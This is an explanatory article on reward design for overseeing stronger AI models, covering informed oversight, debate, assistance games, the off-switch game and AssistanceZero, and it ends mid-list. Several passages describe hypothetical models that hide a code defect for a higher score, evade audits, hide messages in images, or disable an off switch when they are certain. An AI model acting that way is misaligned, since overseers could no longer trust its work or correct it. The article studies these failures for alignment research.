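# Cooperative and adversarial reward design for supervising a stronger AI

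## Rewards that align or oppose an overseer and a stronger model

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of action that earned high rewards. A short program can compute the reward for a game of chess, but nobody can write one that does so for a legal contract or medical advice, so developers have someone judge the work. The standard method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores.

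The overseer is the person or AI system whose judgement sets the reward. RLHF depends on an overseer who can tell good work from bad, which becomes harder as the work becomes more difficult. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes fact-checking AI answers as a task that people already find difficult. A stronger model is more capable or better informed than its overseer on the task, so it can produce work whose faults the overseer misses. Reward design must then address two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is who competes with whom. The rewards can give the overseer and model a common goal, oppose them, or set models against one another with the overseer as judge. The second is who measures the outcome that earns the reward.

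### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. In the three invented tables below, the overseer picks a row and the model picks a column. The first number in each cell is the overseer's payoff, and the second is the model's.

Rewards are shared when the same quantity determines the reward for both the overseer and the model. Suppose the overseer can convey a task through a written rule or through examples, and the model can rely on either.

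| | Model goes by the rule | Model goes by the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer writes a rule | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Overseer gives examples | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own. Two cells here are equilibria, the one worth 2 to each player and the one worth 1. Both are also stable, which means that learning players approach them and return after a small disturbance. A pair that has settled on examples will stay there unless one player starts using the rule more than a third of the time. A shared reward therefore removes the conflict but can still leave both players with half of what they could have had.

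When rewards are opposed, the overseer's gain is the model's loss, and vice versa. In a simple example, the model hides a defect in one of two parts of its work, and the overseer has time to inspect only one.

| | Model hides it in part A | Model hides it in part B |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects part A | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Overseer inspects part B | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as they do in this one. No cell is an equilibrium, because the losing player would have done better by switching choices. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose at random with equal odds. Players that take turns reacting to each other's last choice never reach it and instead cycle through the four cells.

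With mixed rewards, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the next table, the overseer can accept work quickly or inspect it in full. The model can disclose the defects it knows of or stay silent, but it loses marks for everything the overseer learns.

| | Model discloses | Model stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts quickly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Overseer inspects in full | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

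Both players prefer quick acceptance of honest work (worth 3 to each) to full inspection of silent work (worth 1 to each). But whatever the other does, the overseer gains 1 by inspecting and the model gains 1 by staying silent. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, full inspection of silent work.

A potential game has a single function whose change equals a player's own gain whenever that player alone changes its strategy. If players improve one at a time and have finitely many strategies, they climb this function until they reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one. With a shared reward, the function is the reward itself. The mixed table also has such a function (0 in the top left cell, 1 in the two cells next to it, 2 in the bottom right), but climbing it leads the players to the outcome that is worse for both. The opposed table has no such function, because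 each of the four moves around the table gains the mover 2, so the function would have to be 8 higher on returning to the starting cell.

### The informed oversight problem

The tables take the payoffs as given, but in training someone has to produce them. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, posed this as the problem of reward engineering: how should an overseer set rewards so that the agent in training does best by making good decisions? His version favors the overseer by assuming that it is smarter than the agent and can spend as long as it likes on each evaluation.

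He considered three approaches. In direct supervision, the overseer scores what the agent did. In imitation learning, the overseer does the task itself, and the agent earns reward for behaving like the overseer. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the overseer's goal from the overseer's behaviour, and that goal becomes the agent's reward.

Imitation fails when the expert and the agent differ in ability. In Christiano's example, an expert stacks blocks quickly and the tower stands 99 times in 100, while a clumsier agent that stacks as quickly knocks it over every time. The agent should stack slowly, but the expert never does, so the agent has no slow stacking to imitate. A stronger model that copies a weaker overseer has the opposite problem, because it gives up the ability that made it worth training. Inverse reinforcement learning has too little evidence to work from, because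 an expert whose towers are always perfect never shows whether height or steadiness matters more. And once a program has inferred a reward function and applies it to the agent's behaviour, this amounts to direct supervision and has the same weaknesses.

Those weaknesses are the informed oversight problem. Suppose an agent is asked to draw an original picture but reworks an existing one instead. The agent needs to look at only one picture to copy it, but the overseer may have to search through every existing picture to establish that the result is a copy. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, gives the general condition for avoiding this problem. Let U(y) be how good an action y really is, and let B(y) be the overseer's estimate, which serves as the reward. B(y) is an efficient estimate relative to the agent if the agent cannot use what it knows to predict which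 way the estimate errs. In that case, maximising B(y) and maximising U(y) are equivalent from the agent's perspective. So the overseer has to know at least as much about the action as the agent does. General intelligence does not guarantee that, because only the agent ran the computation that selected the action.

Two of Arbital's examples show the gap. In the first, an agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and the overseer wants to know whether that part belongs to a full solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle, but its own solutions mostly differ from the agent's, so they don't show whether the agent's part can be completed. In the second, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no secret message in the pixels, but it cannot detect such messages and so has to give every cat picture the same score. A comment on the entry points out that the two cases differ. The Sudoku agent can prove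 its answer is good by showing the whole grid, and it is easy to reward it for doing so. A short proof can show that a picture contains a message but not that it contains none, and an agent seeking a high score has no reason to reveal a message.

Taylor (2016) lists informed oversight among eight topics in a research agenda and describes it as the problem of training a system to take actions that help its overseer assess it accurately. The Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats informed oversight as a sufficient condition for ruling out misalignment. The overseer must know everything the AI system knew when it produced an output, and must always be right when it endorses that output. The report counts everything the system contains as knowledge, including habits from training that the system could not put into words. This standard is demanding,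 but it does not cover harm that the system had no way to foresee.

Christiano's first remedy was to let the overseer see how the agent arrived at its action. If a drawing program attended to a particular painting while it worked, the overseer can look at the same painting, but there may be nothing so convenient to look at if the program memorised the painting in its weights. His next remedy was to train the agent to explain itself. He pointed out that training pushes the agent towards a high evaluation, while useful information sometimes lowers the evaluation, a conflict that runs through the whole subject.

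### A hidden defect, scored twice

As an invented example of the conflict, suppose a model writes a billing program with a defect that drops one invoice in a thousand, and the overseer's tests miss it. The overseer scores the program at 0.9 if the model stays silent and 0.4 if it points out the defect. If the model stays silent, the program loses the firm money over the following year and turns out to have been worth only 0.1. If the model discloses the defect, a programmer repairs it and the program is worth 0.7.

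| | Overseer's score on delivery | True result after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model stays silent | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model discloses the defect | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The model gains 0.5 by staying silent when its reward equals the score, and 0.6 by disclosing when its reward equals the true result. In the second case their interests align, since the overseer also wants a good program. Only the measured quantity differs between the two columns; the model's abilities and the overseer's wishes are the same. Rewarding the model by score does not make the game zero-sum. If the program had been sound, a score of 0.9 would have suited both of them, and their interests diverge only where the model knows of something bad that the overseer cannot see.

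*Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, by Saunders, discusses a possible repair raised by Christiano, which is to reward the sum of the overseer's evaluation and a measure of how informative the model's explanation was. In the billing example, the bonus for disclosure has to exceed 0.5 to change the model's choice. With a bonus of 0.6, a program with a disclosed defect earns 1.0, while a sound program with nothing to disclose earns 0.9. The model then scores highest by building in defects and reporting them. Saunders also finds that the problem arises when a good explanation lowers the evaluation.

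Another repair is to penalise forbidden actions. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a check that catches them with some nonzero probability, however small, and a penalty inversely proportional to that probability, so that any action the agent knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward. If an audit would find the billing defect 5 times in 100, a penalty of 18 reduces the expected reward for silence to zero (0.9 − 0.05 × 18), below the 0.4 for disclosure. This works only while the model cannot influence the audit. If it learns to write defects that the audit finds once in 100 times, the expected reward for silence rises to 0.72, above that for disclosure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a similar case, in which a trading system earns reward for profit and loses reward when someone catches it trading on inside information,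 so training favours fraud that nobody detects.

The remaining option is to base rewards on the true result, which someone has to measure. How hard that is depends on the task. Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration* describes Christiano's thought experiment of an employer whose staff are much smarter than he is. If he wants a computer chip layout, he can test each proposal and pay accordingly. If he wants them to design an AI system that will act on its own, no test is enough, because a system built to serve the designers' values has an incentive to appear to serve his while he is watching. One option Christiano lists, paying only after the idea has been in use, therefore works for the chip but not for the AI system.

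When the true result arrives late, evaluators can use a forecast instead. *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators simulated future outcomes before they judge an AI consultant's advice. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, users got more real benefit than under RLHF with immediate feedback and were about as satisfied. This is encouraging for advice whose consequences are short-term and easy to picture. According to the paper, a simple simulation may miss causes that unfold over many stages. A billing error that surfaces in an audit a year later seems to be such a case.

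Sometimes evidence of the true result never reaches the overseer. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), the human sees only an empty log. With probability 1 − p_H, the human assumes the agent stopped immediately, which would be worth 0. With probability p_H, the human suspects what really happened, which is worth −(5 + r), where r is a parameter of the example. Subject to one side condition, RLHF selects the concealing policy whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 5, the human would have to suspect concealment at least half the time they saw an empty log to prevent this.

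The overseer can also ask an AI system for help with the measuring, but an overseer who simply adopts that system's verdict is leaving the measuring to another model. Jain and colleagues found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better for fact-checking than using either alone, and that an AI assistant made the human raters more accurate. The raters relied on the assistant too much when it showed them its explanation, confidence and verdict, and more sensibly when it showed only search results and evidence.

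### Where opposition can lie

"Adversarial" training can refer to different kinds of contest, including one in which the model competes directly with its overseer. *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* deliberately sets up such a contest by rewarding the agent when the overseer fails to predict a hidden variable. The proposal predicts that the agent will look for a representation that it can decode easily and the overseer cannot. Rewards based on a score unintentionally create a milder version of this contest. In both cases, greater model capability works against the overseer.

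The model may instead compete with an equal while the overseer judges. In Christiano's example, an employer hires one team to propose an idea and another to convince him that the idea is bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* applies this approach to a contract of several thousand pages, which no lawyer could check in reasonable time. A second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, and a person reads those lines. In debate, the best-known scheme of this type, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The models play a zero-sum game against each other, and the overseer has no stake in which one wins. But the overseer still has to evaluate the arguments, and a team that wants to win will try emotional appeals and scare tactics if these work on the overseer.

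Finally, the model may compete with a monitor that learns alongside it. Imitation learning often works this way: one network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the overseer's, and the agent earns reward when it fools that network. The copied picture gets through here as well, because a derivative work is as hard for the network to recognise as it is for the overseer. Google DeepMind's report advises caution about using a monitor as a training signal, since the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. In the comments on the LessWrong post *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, one participant argues that good oversight can keep an adversarial relationship from arising, while another thinks that a great deal depends on how far developers can safely train against such monitors.

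Researchers have proposed three kinds of reward design. The first gives the overseer and the model the same reward, as in the assistance games of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where only the human knows the reward and the robot therefore has a reason to learn it. The second has equally capable models compete before the overseer, because a strong opponent may be able to point out faults too subtle for a weak judge to find. The third combines the two, for instance by rewarding one model for solutions that a weaker checker can verify while another model tries to fool the checker.

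## Shared rewards in assistance games

Employees have their own interests, and an employer has to design wages that take those interests into account. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, argues for a shared reward on the grounds that artificial agents, unlike employees, have only the objectives their developers give them. Misalignment in AI therefore "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent". If developers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. Since they can't, the paper proposes giving the robot the same reward as the human and letting it learn what that reward is as it works.

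Assistance games were meant to avoid the faults of two older approaches. One is to write down a fixed objective, but a vacuum robot rewarded for each piece of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The other is inverse reinforcement learning. The LessWrong post *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* describes a naive plan of this kind to infer human values from a large database of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise them.

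Inferring a person's reward from their behavior has two flaws as a way to design a robot assistant. First, a robot that observes someone's mornings might infer a taste for coffee and adopt it, when it should be making coffee for the person. This is easily fixed by making the human's reward the robot's objective. Second, the inference assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if alone. Someone who wants a robot to learn about coffee would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if its first attempts are bad.

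### The game and its solution

An assistance game, or CIRL game, has two players, a human H and a robot R. In the terms used so far, the human is the overseer and the robot is the model. The game consists of:

- a set S of world states;
- a set of actions for each player, A_H and A_R;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which gives the probability of each next state after the two players act;
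- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one, and only the human sees it;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives the payoff to both players;
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

In every round, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but the robot doesn't see it and has to infer θ from the human's behaviour. Because they share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

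A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. General algorithms for finding the best policies for two cooperating agents with separate private information need time that grows doubly exponentially. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this to replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human takes the action assigned to the true θ, and the coordinator uses that action to update its probabilities for θ.

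The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent making decisions in a world it cannot fully see. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. If θ can take ten values and the human has three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules, and each further value of θ triples the number. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor. The method relies on the human having full information, so it can work out the human's choice for each θ separately. It also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger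 games solved this way, the human's optimal behaviour included teaching, and the robot received more reward by interpreting it as teaching.

The reduction assumes that both players follow a plan they agreed on in advance. If several plans are equally good, a person and a robot that haven't agreed on one may follow different ones. This is the coordination problem from the earlier game of rules and examples, and the 2016 paper leaves it to future work.

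### Why teaching beats expert demonstration

The paper illustrates teaching with a robot that helps a person make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially believes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It receives no further information, so its best choice is to act as if θ were the mean of its belief.

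In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert makes whatever is worth most at that moment, which means two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if θ is above it. Making one of each is equally good only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert and sees two staples infers that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, takes the mean, 0.25, as its estimate, and makes 90 staples.

Suppose θ is really 0.49, so that the person slightly prefers staples.

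| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples (expert) | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each (teacher) | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making one of each yields 51 in total for any θ, while making two staples, followed by 90 more from the robot, yields 92(1 − θ). Making one of each is therefore at least as good when θ is at least 41/92, and the same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92. In the equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. Expert demonstration is not part of any equilibrium here, because the person would gain by departing from it even if the robot still expected an expert.

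The teacher's gain over the expert is large when θ is near the middle of its range but small on average. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and the robot earn 69, and the teacher and the robot earn 69.27. If the robot could read θ directly, the average would rise only to 69.28, so the teacher's three possible signals provide nearly all the benefit of knowing θ. The gain also depends on the teacher choosing well when to make one of each. If the teacher did so throughout the middle third of θ's range, the average would fall to 68.1, below the expert's.

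The paper also tests teaching in a grid navigation task, where a demonstrator steered for the first half of each run and the robot took over for the second. The expert demonstrator drove straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrator also visited another good spot so that the robot would learn about both. Regret was measured as the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. With three features determining the reward, regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching ones. With ten features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. Both demonstrators were programs, and the teaching program was designed around the robot's method of inference, so the results show how much good teaching can help but not whether people teach this well.

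### The off-switch game

A shared reward also changes a robot's incentive to resist correction. A robot with a fixed objective cannot achieve it after being switched off, so it has an incentive to prevent shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a small assistance game in which this incentive disappears.

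A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose U is +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the human never makes a mistake.

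| Robot's choice | If U = +2 | If U = −1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | −1 | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 2 | 0 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 |

Deferring is best because the human allows the action if it is good and presses the switch if it is bad, which avoids a loss. The advantage over acting at once is 0.4, the probability of a bad action multiplied by the loss it would cause. The advantage over switching off is 1.2, the expected benefit of the good action. In the general theorem, the incentive to defer is the smaller of these two advantages. If the human makes no errors, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0.

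The result depends on the switch giving the robot information about whether the action is good. Suppose instead that lightning has a one-in-two chance of turning the robot off, whether or not the action is good. Waiting is then worth 0.4, half the 0.8 from acting at once, so the robot does better to act. The same is true if the designer models the human as another random part of the environment. In this respect the off-switch game differs from an earlier approach by Nate Soares and colleagues, who tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that approach could at best make the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

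The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain. If the probability of a good action rises from 0.6 to 0.99, acting at once is worth 1.97 and deferring is worth 1.98. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of human error would then make deferring worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for humans with bounded rationality, using real machine-learning models. In this analysis, an AI system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

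Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot generates the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, so designers cannot simply add uncertainty until it always defers. More uncertainty makes the robot more inclined to defer but worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

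The theorem gives the robot a reason to defer that comes from its own objective. This result requires that the human judges U correctly and that the robot's prior leaves room for it to be wrong, and the robot may stop deferring if either condition fails. *The Oversight Game* (2025) generalises the choice between acting and asking to many steps and includes the off-switch game as a special case.

### Learning the reward while acting on it

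Most practical methods, including RLHF, first learn a reward function from people and then optimise it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues that an assistant whose single policy both learns about the reward and acts on it can do useful things that a two-stage system cannot, because it can take into account how its actions will affect what it learns.

The paperclip game shows a drawback of separating learning from acting. The robot learns nothing more about θ in the second stage, so the best it can do is act on its average estimate. It therefore has no reason to ask questions or keep its options open.

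In an invented example, a person wants either 90 paperclips or 90 staples by evening, with equal probability, and the robot can't ask which until noon. The robot needs the morning to cut enough wire and the afternoon to bend it, and both products use the same wire. A two-stage robot could wait until noon to learn the reward, but then it would have time to make only 45 of the right item. It could instead guess and start at once, making 90 of the right item half the time and none otherwise, which also averages 45. An assistant that plans to ask at noon cuts wire all morning and then makes 90 of the right item.

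By the same reasoning, the assistant asks fewer questions. It can wait to ask which size of staple the person likes until it knows that the person wants staples, whereas a two-stage learner has to settle everything that might matter before it acts.

Developers can recover some of the benefit by repeating the two stages and collecting new feedback after each round of training, since mistakes from one round can inform the next. Within each round, however, the system still optimises a fixed estimate, so it gains nothing by preparing for an answer it has not yet received.

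Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, add two criticisms of RLHF. First, annotators can mistake a bad answer for a good one, which rewards deception, while in an assistance game the reward depends on θ whatever the human thinks of the result. Second, RLHF usually rewards each response by itself, which discourages a chatbot from asking what the user meant, because a question rarely looks as good as an answer. They describe a related problem with coding assistants based on autocompletion, which predict what the programmer will type next when it might be more useful to do something the programmer isn't doing.

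The first complaint relies on the assumption that training can reward the assistant according to θ. This is true by definition in the mathematical game, but in practice it depends on who measures the outcome.

### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, usually with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types (including air). Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 point for each incorrect one. The program that runs the game has the plan, so it can calculate this reward exactly.

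The researchers fixed a model of the human first and then trained an assistant to work with it. Shah and colleagues had shown that fixing the human model turns the game into an ordinary POMDP for the assistant alone. It also means that the simulated human doesn't learn to teach the assistant during training, as it would in the original theory, where both sides adapt to each other.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built 0% of the house. An untrained assistant places mostly wrong blocks and loses points, so it first learns to build almost nothing. The shared reward makes learning harder because the score also depends on the human's moves. The best variant built 7.2% of the house, after the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own moves and added a training signal for correct blocks. They point out that rewarding only the assistant's own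 moves is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant may gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It adapts AlphaZero, the system that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the rules and the score, but here the score depends on a hidden plan and the next position depends on a person. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs:

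- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The search uses the last two to simulate the results of each move. For example, if the network gives a stone block a 70% chance of being right at some position, placing it there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With the same simulated human used to train PPO, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's placements and removals from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so the advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

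The assistant's performance also depended on the model of the human used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people, and in half of them an experienced player acted as the assistant. Models that built as efficiently as possible predicted people's moves poorly. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted moves well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined the two approaches, searching for high-reward moves while staying close to what people usually do.

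The researchers then compared three ways of training an assistant, using the combined model as the human.

| Assistant | Share of house built by the assistant | Human's placements and removals |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the human's next move | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The two competing assistants correspond to autocompletion and to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of chatbot training before the reward model. The comparison did not include a full RLHF assistant because people would have had to judge single moves, and it is hard to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

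In one study, 16 people each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order, without knowing which assistant they had. They rated the expert human assistant 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitating assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the participant removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

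This is good evidence that a shared reward can train a useful assistant when the goal is hidden and there are far too many possible goals to list. It is weaker evidence on whether assistance games beat RLHF, because the comparison did not include RLHF. The imitating assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation with an exact reward, so some of the gap may come from AssistanceZero having more training signal.

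### How well two learners can coordinate

Neither the 2016 paper nor AssistanceZero shows how a human and an assistant who are both learning can arrive at a good pair of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of the game.

In each of T rounds, the human sees a new θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant sees, unlike in the original game. The θ values can be any sequence fixed before play starts.

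The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. One policy assigns a human action to each θ, and the other assigns a response to each human action. With ten values of θ and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ such pairs, too many to try. The algorithms guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark's reward, minus a shortfall per round that vanishes as T grows. If the best pair would have averaged 0.9 per round, the players are guaranteed an average of at least about 0.57 in the long run.

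The fraction comes from the structure of the problem, which amounts to choosing a menu of entries of the form "if the human does x, the assistant does y", with only one entry allowed for each x. For any θ, the human picks the entry that gives the highest reward. A new entry helps less when the menu is already long, a property called submodularity. This lets efficient algorithms find a menu that achieves at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best menu's value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists think is false.

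Besides choosing a good menu, the players have to arrive at it separately. In the first algorithm, the human works out a good joint plan from the θ values so far and plays the human part of it, while the assistant learns from rewards which responses work well. This works if the human changes plans rarely and the assistant adapts quickly after each change. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players begin with a shared code in which sequences of human actions stand for assistant policies, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

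The hardness result means that even when two players have exactly the same reward, no efficient method will get them close to the best joint behaviour in some games. This is a worst-case limit, and a typical task may be much easier. The positive result requires the human to follow an algorithm as well, which is a practical weakness because people choosing their own actions may change plans more often than the guarantee allows.

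### Resolving the goal in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, instead look for games that are easy to solve exactly. In the games they study, the human moves first in each round, and a single move can reveal the goal if the robot interprets it as a message.

Their example is a human and a robot building one of two Tetris shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. Suppose the human wants A, but the robot initially assigns A a probability of only 0.2.

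A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human acts as if building alone. Someone building A would always place the block at the side, and someone building B would do so half the time. A block at the side therefore raises the robot's probability for A from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. B is still more likely, so the robot completes B. A block on top would confirm B, so no move by the human gets the robot to build A. This holds whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3, however rational it assumes the human to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling.

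The method adds two levels of reasoning. A human who wants B and knows how the ordinary robot reasons would place the block on top, because a block at the side leaves some chance that the robot will build A. A human who wants A would place it at the side, the only move that keeps A possible. A robot that expects the human to reason this way can then treat a block at the side as a clear sign of A, even though the two moves are equally good for someone building B alone. In the class of games the paper defines, further levels of reasoning add nothing, and the resulting pair of strategies is optimal for the whole game.

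Other researchers have objected that such a robot relies on the human intending to teach, and may go wrong if the human just does the task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot responds more to the human's actions either way, which gives the human more control over the result. This is convincing for a human who wants A, who otherwise had no control, but less so for one who wants B and happens to place a block at the side without thinking about the robot. The robot now interprets that action as a request for A.

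The method also needs a distinct action for each goal the human might have to single out. Two placements are enough for two shapes, but the Minecraft game has over 20,000 possible actions and about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so no single move could identify the right house.

### Assistants more capable than the human

The definition of an assistance game allows the robot to be far more capable than the human. In the office-supplies example, the robot makes 90 or 100 items while the person makes two. A gap this large makes teaching more valuable, because a small sacrifice by the human directs a much larger effort by the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, the human and the robot in the off-switch game could stand for the human race and all AI systems combined. Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling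 superintelligent AI.

The experiments have not tested this. In the navigation task, demonstrator and robot could make the same moves. The 2026 online algorithms and the one-round method don't assume that either player is more able, and the block-building example gives both players the same placements. In Minecraft, AI builders that could see the plan were much faster than people. After five minutes, one trained with PPO had finished 96% of the house, while people had finished 42%. But the assistant, which couldn't see the plan, was less helpful than an experienced human player.

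In all these games, the human also has better information about what matters, knowing either θ or whether the proposed action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider players who know different things about the world, but in their example the robot lacks a crucial fact and the human can see disaster coming. In informed oversight, the model has the better information. A person may know that they want a billing program that drops no invoices but be unable to tell whether the program they are given drops any.

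Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how an assistance game could train language models on such tasks. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, and the assistant would talk with it over several turns. A second language model would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user. For programming, the reward could come from tests hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had missed. With a hidden test for dropped invoices, the model in the billing example would be rewarded for repairing or reporting the defect.

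Their proposal relies on either a judge as powerful as the assistant or someone having thought of the right test. An assistant stronger than any available judge may be able to fool both the judge and the user, in which case its reward depends on the judge's verdict instead of on θ.

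## Other training schemes with a shared reward

In an assistance game, the assistant has to work out a goal that only the human knows. Other schemes also give two players a shared reward, but without a hidden goal. In one, a human does a task in a way that a model can copy. In another, a human and a model jointly learn when the model needs supervision. In the rest, a critic (a model that gives feedback on another model's work) earns reward when the other model does well after reading the critic's advice.

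### Meeting halfway

Christiano wanted to combine direct supervision with imitation. Direct supervision, which rewards what the overseer approves of, suits a model too weak to fool the overseer, while imitation suits a model capable enough to copy the overseer. A real system may fall between the two, able to manipulate people but not to imitate them. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human do the task in a way that is easy to imitate.

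The scheme has three players: Hugh, the human overseer; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, a second AI system that evaluates them. A round goes as follows:

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task, such as writing an explanatory document of a given quality.
2. Eva looks at the two results and guesses which is whose.
3. If she is right, Eva gains 1 and Arthur loses 1. If she is wrong, Arthur gains 1 and Eva loses 1.
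4. Hugh finds out how Eva tells them apart and changes his method so that his work looks more like Arthur's. He must still complete the task.
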